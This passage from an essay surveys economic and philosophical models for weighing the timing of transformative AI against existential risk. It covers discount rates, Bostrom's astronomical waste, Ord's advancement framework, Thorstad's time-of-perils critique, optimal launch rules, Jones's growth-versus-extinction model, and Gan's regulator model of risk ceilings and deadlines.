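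But a pure time preference of 1 percent still requires very high saving. If η is 1.5 and capital earns 5 percent a year, it lowers the best saving rate in that model only from 67 to 53 percent. Lowering the rate to 20 percent would take a pure time preference of 3.5 percent. Raising η to 3 is more effective than the 1 percent preference, since it lowers the saving rate to one third with no pure time preference. Greaves reports that some economists therefore favor a higher η instead of Arrow's conclusion. Others point out that if technology makes later people rich anyway, there is less need to save for them.

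A more basic reply, which Greaves attributes to Cowen and Parfit among others, is that the sacrifice follows only if people must always do whatever produces the most good. Most people think they may spend money on a holiday even though it would do more good for a stranger in poverty, and they don't conclude that the stranger's wellbeing is worth less than their own. Similarly, future people's wellbeing can be worth as much as ours even if we aren't obliged to give up two thirds of our income for them.

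Arrow's own view was similar. He suggested that each generation may give itself extra weight while treating all later generations alike. Each generation controls only what it hands to the next, which then makes its own choice. He argued that the resulting saving looks much as though society discounted the future at a steady rate, even though nobody in it does.

A limit on how much people must sacrifice for later generations could matter a great deal for AI policy. For instance, people now alive might not have to give up every medical benefit they would otherwise live to receive. But such a limit doesn't make a good event in 2085 any less good than the same event in 2035.

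### The chance that nobody will be there

Koopmans's argument assumes that the world never ends, but humanity may well die out. Chichilnisky and colleagues show that one can consistently add up everyone's wellbeing at full weight if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. Each generation's wellbeing is then multiplied only by the probability that the generation will exist. On this basis, Stern rejected pure time preference but discounted later wellbeing by 0.1 percent a year, his figure for the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than climate change. At that rate, wellbeing keeps 95 percent of its weight after fifty years and 90 percent after a century.

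*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* defends a broader version, in which planners discount future wellbeing to allow for outcomes that their model leaves out. Both versions discount later benefits because they might not arrive. A benefit that does arrive is worth as much as it would be today.

A fixed discount rate causes trouble when policy can change the chance of extinction. Suppose the chance is 0.2 percent a year and a treaty would halve it. Humanity's chance of surviving another century would rise from 82 to 90 percent. An economist who discounted everything at 0.2 percent, with or without the treaty, would miss that increase, which is the treaty's main benefit. A steady yearly rate also can't describe a one-time risk, and the danger from AI may come mostly at the transition. If launching a superintelligence carried a one-time 10 percent risk of extinction, everyone who might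 live afterwards would have at most a 90 percent chance of existing, no matter how long after the launch they would be born.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who take extinction seriously may do less to prevent it. In their model, humanity faces the same chance of extinction in every period, each person faces the same risk of death at every age, and people have no other reason to discount the future. A purely selfish person discounts for both risks. If the population is stable, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves discounts only for extinction, because births offset individual deaths but cannot offset extinction.

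If such a person raises their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction from 1 to 2 percent, a benefit fifty years away falls from 61 to 36 percent of its full weight. Long-term investments then look less attractive, and Growiec and Prettner think this includes investments in preventing extinction. They make an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, but that exception is very large, since lowering the risk is the purpose of such measures.

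The paradox still has some basis. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the average time humanity has left is 1 divided by the yearly risk, or 50 years if the risk is 2 percent. A policy that permanently cuts a 2 percent risk by 0.1 percentage points adds fewer than three years, while the same cut to a 0.2 percent risk adds 500 years. Small improvements in safety are therefore worth much less when great danger remains, but a policy that removed most of the danger would be worth a great deal. Growiec and Prettner derived their result mathematically and did not test whether people who learn of the danger become more impatient.

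### When nobody is sure of the rate

Greaves also discusses the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that uncertainty about the right discount rate should lower the rate for the distant future. If 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be correct, Weitzman would average the weights that the two rates give to a future benefit, rather than average the rates themselves to get 3 percent.

| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Effective yearly rate |
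|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.614 | 0.760 | 2.8% |
| 50 | 0.608 | 0.087 | 0.348 | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.008 | 0.189 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.007 | less than 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.1% |

If the correct discount rate is 5 percent, a benefit a century away has almost no weight, so nearly all of its average weight comes from the possibility that the correct rate is 1 percent. The effective rate over that century is about 1.7 percent, and it falls towards 1 percent over longer periods. A flat 3 percent rate would give the same benefit a weight of only 0.05, less than a third of the average in the table.

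The economist Christian Gollier showed that a calculation that looks just as reasonable gives the opposite result. A pound invested for a century grows to £2.70 at 1 percent and about £131 at 5 percent. The average is £67, equivalent to a rate of about 4.3 percent. With this method, the effective rate rises over time. Greaves explains that neither average is fundamental. A project should be judged by whether it raises expected wellbeing, which depends partly on how rich people will be when the return on capital turns out high or low. Most economists who have worked on the puzzle now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about why it holds and under what conditions. Governments have also used declining rates. A French official report of 2005 recommended 4 percent for the first thirty years and 2 percent after that.

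Declining discount rates can lead a government to make a plan and later abandon it without learning anything new. Mogensen doubts that this is irrational for a society, because the people who abandon the plan are not the people who made it.

Someone could apply Weitzman's method to pure time preference. Greaves notes that treating moral doubt like doubt about facts is controversial, and here one must also assume that the rival views agree on what wellbeing is worth today. With those assumptions, a person who thought annual rates of 0 and 3 percent equally likely to be right would always give future wellbeing at least half the weight of present wellbeing. Delaying a benefit from 2035 to 2085 would reduce its value by about a third, while delaying one from 2535 to 2585 would reduce it by practically nothing.

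## Sooner or safer: the value of humanity's whole future

Even if wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs, an earlier date for transformative AI could be better because it might increase how much wellbeing there will ever be. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and humanity will not last forever. Someone who takes the impersonal view therefore has a reason to hurry, but also a reason to be careful, since extinction would destroy humanity's whole future. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have compared the two reasons, and both think safety matters far more than speed.

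### The cost of a second's delay

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity forgoes for each second it delays settling the stars. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about ten trillion (10^13) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. A century has about three billion seconds, so if each person lives for about a century, every second of delay means that more than ten trillion people never come to exist, though nobody dies as a result.

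A second estimate is far higher because it assumes that computers could run human minds. Bostrom supposed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. Each star could then support 10^25 minds, and a one-second delay would mean about 10^29 fewer lives.

Both estimates assume that people can settle other stars on this scale and that the lives there would be worth living. They also assume that extra happy lives make the world better, however many there are already. Bostrom pointed out that the argument works even if only a significant part of what is valuable adds up in this way. He thought it could also hold if later wellbeing were discounted somewhat, though a steady rate of even 0.1 percent a year would reduce a benefit 100,000 years away to practically nothing.

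Bostrom put lowering existential risk ahead of speeding up technology, because extinction would lose the whole future and a delay would lose only a small part of it. He did so even though, on these numbers alone, bringing technology forward by one second would seem to do more good than almost anything else a person could do. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 10 million years of delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he put the figure at more than 10 million. People could realistically delay technology only by years or decades. With a billion-year future, a fifty-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by more than 1 in 20 million.

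This argument supports delay only if delay makes humanity safer. If waiting fifty years raised the overall risk, perhaps by leaving people without a defence against an engineered disease, the same reasoning would count strongly against waiting. The argument depends on the impersonal view, as Bostrom acknowledged.

According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* entry, Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for what humanity would lose by expanding into space late, but many writers now use it for what humanity would lose by never expanding.

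### A shrinking universe

Delay also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so even light from Earth can never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated that a signal leaving Earth today could eventually reach anything now within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and about three pass out of reach each year.

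Each year of delay loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of them, and waiting 100 million years about 2 percent. Only delays of around a billion years would lose a large share, about 20 percent. These percentages are nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at only a few percent of the speed of light. Ord (2020) therefore rejected a "grand strategy of haste" in *The precipice*.

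Even a tiny improvement in safety can be worth the loss of three galaxies. Extinction would lose all 20 billion, so a 1 in 5 billion chance of it means losing four galaxies on average. By this measure, a fifty-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100 million. This threshold is lower than the 1 in 20 million above because it includes only the galaxies that pass out of reach, not the years in which nobody uses the rest.

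Ord's figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. He notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model, and that without the acceleration these limits might not apply.

### The area under the curve

Bostrom's estimate of the value lost to delay assumes that starting later leaves humanity less time, which would be true if humanity lasted until the stars burned out. But humanity might instead end because of something it does, and then an earlier start could also mean an earlier end.

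Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to compare these possibilities. He draws the future as a curve whose height, v(t), is the value of humanity's existence at time t. For a classical utilitarian this would be all the happiness at that moment minus all the suffering. The curve stops at time τ (tau), when humanity comes to an end, and the value of the whole future is the area under it:

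V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt

An advancement slides the whole curve to an earlier date without changing its shape. If all progress moved ahead by one year, the world in 2030 would have the science, wealth, laws and moral attitudes that it would otherwise have had in 2031.

Let A be the value of the coming year, B the value of everything after it until humanity's original end, and C the value of one more year after that, if humanity had survived to see it. Without the advancement, the future is worth A + B.

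Suppose first that the end date is fixed, because an asteroid will strike or the sun will burn out. The advancement skips A and adds C, so the future is worth B + C. The gain is C − A, roughly the value of a year at the final quality minus the value of a year at today's quality.

Now suppose that the end comes earlier too. For example, humanity might be certain to destroy itself soon after inventing a particular weapon, and faster progress would bring that invention sooner. The advancement still skips A but no longer adds C, so the future is worth only B. That is less than it would be worth without the advancement, by a year at today's quality.

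A short imaginary future shows both results. Its quality starts at 1 and rises to 10:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 32 |
| One year's advancement, end date fixed | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 41 |
| One year's advancement, end comes forward too | 4 | 7 | 10 | 10 | none | 31 |

The advancement gains 9 if the end date is fixed and loses 1 if it moves. In his 2024 Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares the loss to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

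If p is the probability that the end moves too, the expected gain is 9(1 − p) − p, or 9 − 10p. This is positive if p is below 90 percent. So even someone who thinks humanity will probably cause its own end could favour an advancement, provided they see a reasonable chance that it won't.

### What the result depends on

The 90 percent threshold comes entirely from the assumption that the last year is ten times as good as this one. If the last year were only twice as good, the threshold would fall to 50 percent. If it were no better than this year, an advancement could never have a positive expected value. The gain depends on how good things are at the very end, so a civilisation that flourished for a million years and then slowly declined would gain little from an earlier start, even with a fixed end date.

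The calculation also assumes that a year at today's quality is worth having. In an online discussion of Ord's essay, one reader suggested that the suffering of factory-farmed animals currently outweighs the good in human lives. If progress will eventually end factory farming, skipping a year would be a gain even if humanity also ended a year sooner. Ord replied that this could well be correct but is very different from the usual case for progress, whose supporters tend to think the world is already good.

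A further assumption is that the advancement does not let humanity avoid any danger. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction this year, and the rest of the future is worth a million years at today's quality. Skipping this year's danger would be worth 100 years, far more than the one year lost. Ord acknowledges that an advancement could be good for this reason even if all later dangers came sooner. Faster progress can reduce a state risk by shortening the time people are exposed to it, but it can't remove a step risk, such as the danger of inventing a particular weapon, if people still invent it.

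Another reader doubted that anything done today could noticeably change the world's value more than a few centuries from now. Ord answered that he was imagining all progress being brought forward together. He argued that living standards in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilisation has developed by then, so a one-year lead would last. He would not expect the same effect from, for example, a health programme that helps a poor country catch up. The reader accepted this reasoning but thought the imagined case too unlikely to guide any decision. That is a fair criticism of the case, but extinction would still matter after a thousand years, so not all effects fade.

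A third reader pointed out that the timing of some events doesn't depend on human progress, including the loss of galaxies to the expansion of space. Ord agreed that such events could be very important. A fourth mentioned an argument that quality of life will eventually level off, so progress today would have little effect on the very long run. Ord replied that one more year at that level could be worth a great deal if people had by then settled billions of worlds. He thought levelling off would make survival more important than speed, though speed would still have some value.

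His framework explains why. If humanity's end date is fixed, the value of a one-year advancement depends on how good the last year is, but not on how many years come before it. But the value of surviving a near-term danger grows with both the quality and the length of the future. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, mostly at a high and steady quality, a one-year advancement is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in its chance of surviving the near future. Ord thinks the improvement in safety would be much easier to achieve, because a year's advancement might take about as much effort as everyone alive could put in over a year.

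### Bringing AI forward alone

No policy can move science, law and morality forward by exactly the same amount, as a reader also objected. Ord referred to a passage in his essay about advancing only some kinds of progress. If advancing everything would be harmful but advancing some parts would be good, advancing only the remaining parts must be even more harmful than advancing everything.

Bostrom calls acting on this idea differential technological development. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, a government might fund better vaccines and disease monitoring before it funds research that would make new viruses easier to build. Ord uses the broader term "differential progress", which also covers improvements in institutions and moral attitudes.

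Bringing transformative AI forward is a change of this kind. If it arrived in 2035 instead of 2045 and everything else stayed on schedule, the world would have the safety research, laws and treaties of 2035 to meet it with. The curve would change shape as well as move, so neither the gain of 9 nor the loss of 1 would apply. The main question would be whether the new order of events made humanity more or less likely to survive.

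If transformative AI arrived ten years earlier, the risk to humanity's future could rise or fall. Researchers and governments would have ten fewer years to prepare, but AI might arrive before some other dangerous technology and help people defend themselves against it. Someone who accepts differential development still has to decide which effect is larger, and the answer may depend on what people would do with the extra decade if AI came later.

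AI might also make all later progress faster, and a permanent speed-up would gain more time with every year that passes. But Ord argues that if the speed-up would eventually happen anyway, causing it now only brings it forward. He thinks this was probably true of farming, which began independently in several parts of the world. If somebody will build transformative AI sooner or later, building it ten years early gains at most about ten years of progress.

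It can be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Ord has argued against developing the ability to deflect asteroids, for example, because people could use the same technology to send an asteroid towards the Earth. A practical doubt also came up in the discussion of Ord's essay. Some supporters of progress accept differential development in theory but think that, apart from a few cases such as bans on certain virus research, governments know too little to steer technology in such detail.

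### If the danger never ends

The case for putting safety first assumes that if humanity survives the coming danger, it will probably last for a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad questions this in *High risk, low reward*. Many of the people who most want to reduce existential risk also think that it is very high, and he argues that this belief weakens their case, because surviving one catastrophe gains less if another is likely to follow.

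In his simplest model, which he takes from Ord, every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of humanity's whole future is then v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of only four centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, and of nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 percent.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave all later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they gain the value of this century and the expected value of later ones, which together come to v/r. The expected gain from the cut is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. Halving the risk is worth half a century's value whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1, and eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one century's value.

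If the risk is 20 percent in every century, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about five years of human life at its present value, but the same cut is worth a delay of more than 10 million years by Bostrom's reasoning.

Thorstad checks whether more hopeful assumptions would restore the larger figure. If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent is worth half a century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century. Rapid growth can make safety extremely valuable, but mainly when the risk is already low.

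The result changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" when it gains the power to destroy itself, and becomes much safer if it learns to control that power. The table gives Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 percent, measured in centuries at today's quality.

| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
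|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Safety is worth most when the dangerous period is short and the period after it is very safe. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday, while the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left. Similarly, humanity would have only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving 50 centuries if the risk were 20 percent per century.

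Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting a safer future too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains in detail how this would make the risk many times lower. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with a total existential risk of 1 in 6. A disease or hostile AI that could destroy everyone on Earth could probably also reach a colony on Mars.

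The argument Thorstad takes most seriously comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that used its resources well would spend more and more on safety until the risk became very small. He objects that consumption causes the danger in this model, whereas people who expect a catastrophe mostly fear new technologies. Real governments may also spend too little, since each country pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only part of the benefit.

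These objections show that nobody can be confident the danger will pass, but they don't show that it will continue. Forecasting a 20 percent risk in every century for thousands of years is bold too. Being unsure whether the danger will pass strengthens the case for safety. A one in ten chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01 percent is enough alone to make the cut from 20 to 18 percent worth 16 centuries. Much of the value then comes from an unlikely outcome with a very large payoff. Some philosophers distrust decisions that rest on such outcomes when the probability is extremely small, but one in ten is not that small.

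Thorstad also leaves open the reply that AI itself might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. He sets this aside as too complicated to settle in one paper. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, likewise limits his criticism to arguments that do not appeal to AI. A single authority could also lock in bad arrangements, so this way out of danger would be safe only if the transition to AI went well.

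If AI could make humanity safe from other dangers, delaying it would prolong our exposure to them as well as lose time. Suppose that those dangers carry a 2 percent chance of extinction per century, and that a successful transition to AI would end them. A fifty-year delay would then carry about a 1 percent chance of extinction before AI arrived. On Bostrom's reasoning, the lost time alone is as bad as a 1 in 20 million chance of extinction, which is 200,000 times smaller. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI itself by more than about one percentage point.

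## How long a society should wait

Even if a fifty-year delay removes enough risk to be worthwhile, a shorter or longer one might be better. A society that could choose when transformative AI arrives would want to wait until another year of delay stopped being worthwhile. Economists and others have modelled this choice, and the best wait can range from nothing to more than a century, depending largely on how quickly safety improves and what people stand to gain from AI.

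### A rule for the launch date

Suppose humanity will launch a superintelligent system only once. If the launch goes wrong, humanity dies out, and if it goes well, existential risk ends for good. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard, m, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. The launch carries a risk, p, which safety research lowers at a rate of s a year.

The chance of surviving both dangers is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well. After a wait of t years, it is

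P(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p(t))

Another year of waiting shrinks the first factor by the fraction m, but it enlarges the second. The launch risk falls by s·p, which is a gain of s·p/(1 − p) as a proportion of the existing chance of success. Waiting pays while that gain exceeds m, so survival is greatest when

s·p/(1 − p) = m

or, rearranged, when p = m/(m + s). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, credits this way of weighing safety against exposure to Damon Binder, who set it out in 2021, and to Bostrom's 2026 paper.

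Suppose the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, the launch risk starts at 50 percent, and safety research lowers that risk at a rate of 10 percent a year. The best time to launch is then after about 39 years, when the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows any of the three numbers.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of surviving both |
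|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 99.0% | 80.8% |
| 20 | 6.8% | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| 39 | 1.0% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Near the best date, the exact year hardly matters. Launching ten years too early or too late lowers the chance of survival by less than one percentage point. For larger errors, launching too early is worse than launching too late, because in this example the launch starts out far more dangerous than the rest of the world. Launching thirty years too early lowers the chance of survival by about 16 points, compared with about 2 points for launching thirty years too late.

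The starting risk changes how long to wait but not how much risk to accept at launch. If the risk started at 10 percent, the best wait would be about 23 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 1 percent. Slower safety research lengthens the best wait, up to a point. If research lowers the risk by 50 percent a year, the best wait is only 11 years. At 2 percent a year, it is about 118 years, and the risk at launch is nearly 5 percent. But if research lowered the risk by less than 0.1 percent a year, it would be best to launch at once, despite a 50 percent risk of extinction, because each year of waiting would add more danger than it removed.

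That last result assumes that only superintelligence can end the background hazard. Under that assumption, a world that never launches will eventually die out, so any gamble is better than waiting forever. The case for gambling would be much weaker if treaties and vaccines could also lower the hazard. The rule also compares each year only with the next, so it can mislead when research advances in bursts. If a breakthrough follows a few years of little progress, the best launch date might be after the breakthrough.

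The rule counts only the survival of humanity. If m were instead the ordinary death rate of people now alive, it would be much larger and the best wait much shorter. The rule also ignores how well people live before or after the launch.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept for higher living standards. In his first model, a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing chooses how many years to run an advanced AI before switching it off. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Safety never improves, so the planner decides only when to stop.

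The best stopping point satisfies

v = g/h

where g is the growth rate, h is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI adds g to everyone's consumption but puts at risk lives worth v times that consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is about 6. With growth of 10 percent and a risk of 1 percent, g/h is 10. The planner should therefore run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

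How soon that happens depends on η (γ in Jones's notation), the term in the Ramsey formula that measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a 33 percent risk of human extinction over that time. If η is 2, consumption has to grow by only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years at a total risk of 4 percent. If η is 3, the wait is 2.4 years and the total risk is 2 percent. Stern used 1 and Nordhaus used 2 in their dispute over climate policy, so a disagreement that economists treat as ordinary changes the acceptable risk of extinction from 33 percent to 4 percent.

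The difference is so large because when η is above 1, there is a limit to how much wellbeing consumption can provide. With an η of 2, on Jones's figures, unlimited wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing by only a sixth, and ordinary economic growth would eventually supply much of that improvement anyway. With an η of 1 there is no limit, so a large enough increase in wealth can make up for almost any risk.

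The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, g/h falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on for any of the three values of η. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the first model can show what the answer depends on but can't be used to pick a number of years.

People might disagree even if they accepted every number, because poorer people gain more from each extra dollar. With an η of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept the 2 percent yearly risk for about five years, while the average American would refuse it outright. A single planner has to settle that conflict, but it never arises in the model because everyone has the same income.

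Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the moment of launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest launch risk that the planner should accept rather than never having AI.

| What AI brings if humanity survives | η = 1.01 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
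| 10% growth, death rate halved | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Unlimited consumption at once, death rate unchanged | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption at once, death rate halved | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When η is 2 or 3, unlimited wealth adds little to what 10 percent growth already offers, but longer lives add a great deal. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. A second century of life does not lose value the way a second car does, and Jones points out that deaths avoided and deaths risked are measured in the same units.

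Giving the future more weight has opposite effects depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If it does not, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner discounts the future less, because extinction then destroys more. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent. That figure is questionable because the model keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and with almost no discounting the extra people dominate the total. In a simpler case, where the number of births each year is fixed and lives double in length, Jones finds that the acceptable risk is still 50 percent. Jones also treats a one in ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten, and acknowledges that many people would not.

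*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar division using a different model. When η is above 1, the model's planner tolerates very little existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth. When η is 1 or less, the planner tolerates far more risk, and the faster the growth, the more it tolerates. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both results come from measuring wellbeing in much the same way.

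Jones's cutoffs show when launching is better than never launching, but not when to launch. He notes that it may be best to delay until people can lower the risk no further, but he leaves that possibility out of the calculation. In his second model, with an η of 2 and 10 percent growth, the cutoff is 4.9 percent. If safety research lowered the risk by 10 percent a year, launching at 4 percent would be better than never launching, but waiting until the risk was between 1 and 2 percent would be better still, because the safety gained each year is worth more than a year of faster growth. Tom Houlden (2024), in a post extending *The AI Dilemma*, added the option of a pause to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind the original results. In the corrected version, some pause is best in certain cases.

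### When going faster is safer

Jones's planner faces a trade-off between growth and survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that there may be no such trade-off, because a society that already has dangerous technology remains at risk even if it stops growing technologically. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

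Their basic argument concerns state risk. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and that a society must pass through a dangerous stretch before it reaches a safe one. If the stretch lasts 50 years at today's pace and the hazard is 0.2 percent a year, the total chance of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. At twice the pace, the stretch lasts 25 years and the chance falls to about 4.9 percent. The faster society spends less time at every level of danger, although people living in it might think it more dangerous because the hazard could climb more steeply from year to year.

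A permanent halt is the worst choice in this model. If technology stops at a level where the hazard is 0.1 percent a year, humanity has only a 37 percent chance of lasting another thousand years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero over longer periods. Returning to a safer past would not help for long. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear stand-offs of the twentieth century again.

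Trammell and Aschenbrenner note two limits to this result. First, speed helps only if the hazard will eventually fall close enough to zero. If it won't, a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Second, the speed-up must apply equally to everything that affects the hazard. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed timetable, and speeding up dangerous technology alone can turn a future with some chance of survival into one with none. Bringing only AI forward would be closer to this example than to speeding up everything equally.

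The explanation for why the hazard would eventually fall builds on Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in which richer societies spend more on safety. In the 2024 version, new technology itself raises the hazard unless policy changes, an assumption meant to answer Thorstad's objection to the earlier model. A planner can give up some consumption to reduce the hazard, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for disease monitoring. At first the planner gives up nothing, so the hazard rises. As people grow richer, the planner gives up an increasing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if η is above 1.

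The important assumption is now that the hazard would always go down if society kept its consumption fixed and devoted all its new productive capacity to safety. That seems reasonable for pollution or car accidents. It's less obvious for a technology that one careless group could use to kill everyone, because other people's safety spending might not stop that group. Without the assumption, catastrophe is unavoidable in the model unless consumption falls to zero.

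Even where the argument holds, the gain from speed is modest. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulated example, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, and by the same arithmetic, standing still for ten years would lower it by a similar amount. So a ten-year pause would still improve the odds of survival if it made a dangerous launch even a few percentage points safer.

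Step risk changes the picture, because developing a risky technology sooner does nothing to reduce its risk. Speed itself may also be dangerous, perhaps because two experiments at once leave less time to notice trouble in either. Suppose that the hazard from development rises with the square of its speed, v. Crossing a stretch of technology of length D takes D/v years, so a background hazard of m adds mD/v to the total. The development adds kv² a year for D/v years, which comes to kvD. The sum,

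D(m/v + kv)

is smallest when v = √(m/k). That speed is never zero as long as there is some background hazard, but if the background hazard is small it can be very slow.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers by Web Smith, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version that makes this point in general terms, then concludes that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." This does not follow, because the best speed may be above zero but below the present speed, and a pause of a few years is not a permanent halt. Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a good argument against stopping technology permanently. But whether frontier AI is now moving too fast depends on how much of its danger comes from the speed of development, which their model takes as an input.

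### A ceiling on risk and a limit on delay

Safety research is the main reason to wait under Binder's rule, but Jones's calculations do not treat it separately. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes it central to a model published in November 2026. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer. A regulator wants to promise that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling. It also wants to promise that no milestone will arrive more than a fixed number of months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The model covers a short period, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task.

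The regulator could easily keep either promise alone. A laboratory that never advanced could stay below the ceiling if its first model was safe enough, and one that ignored safety could meet the deadline. Keeping both promises requires a certain amount of safety knowledge by a certain date, so safety research must reach a minimum productivity. Below that minimum, no schedule would let the regulator keep both.

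In Gan's numerical scenario, the most capable model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling without any safety research. To reach the ceiling, research would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The period lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, for a total of 30. That is more than enough time if research is as productive as the scenario assumes, but too little if it is less than 57 percent as productive (17.2/30).

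This is a bare minimum, because a laboratory that spends everything on safety never builds the more capable model. Gan therefore describes a policy that would work. The laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so following that path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Gan leaves open whether any policy can keep them if the figure is between 57 and 69 percent.

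At 69 percent, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. It reduces the value of the services customers would receive over five years by 13 percent. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because services later become so much larger. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months throughout, which a company with no revenue for two and a half years might struggle to pay for. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, a less drastic version needs only 7.5 months of pure safety work and reduces the value of five-year services by 4.1 percent, also with about an 8 percent risk.

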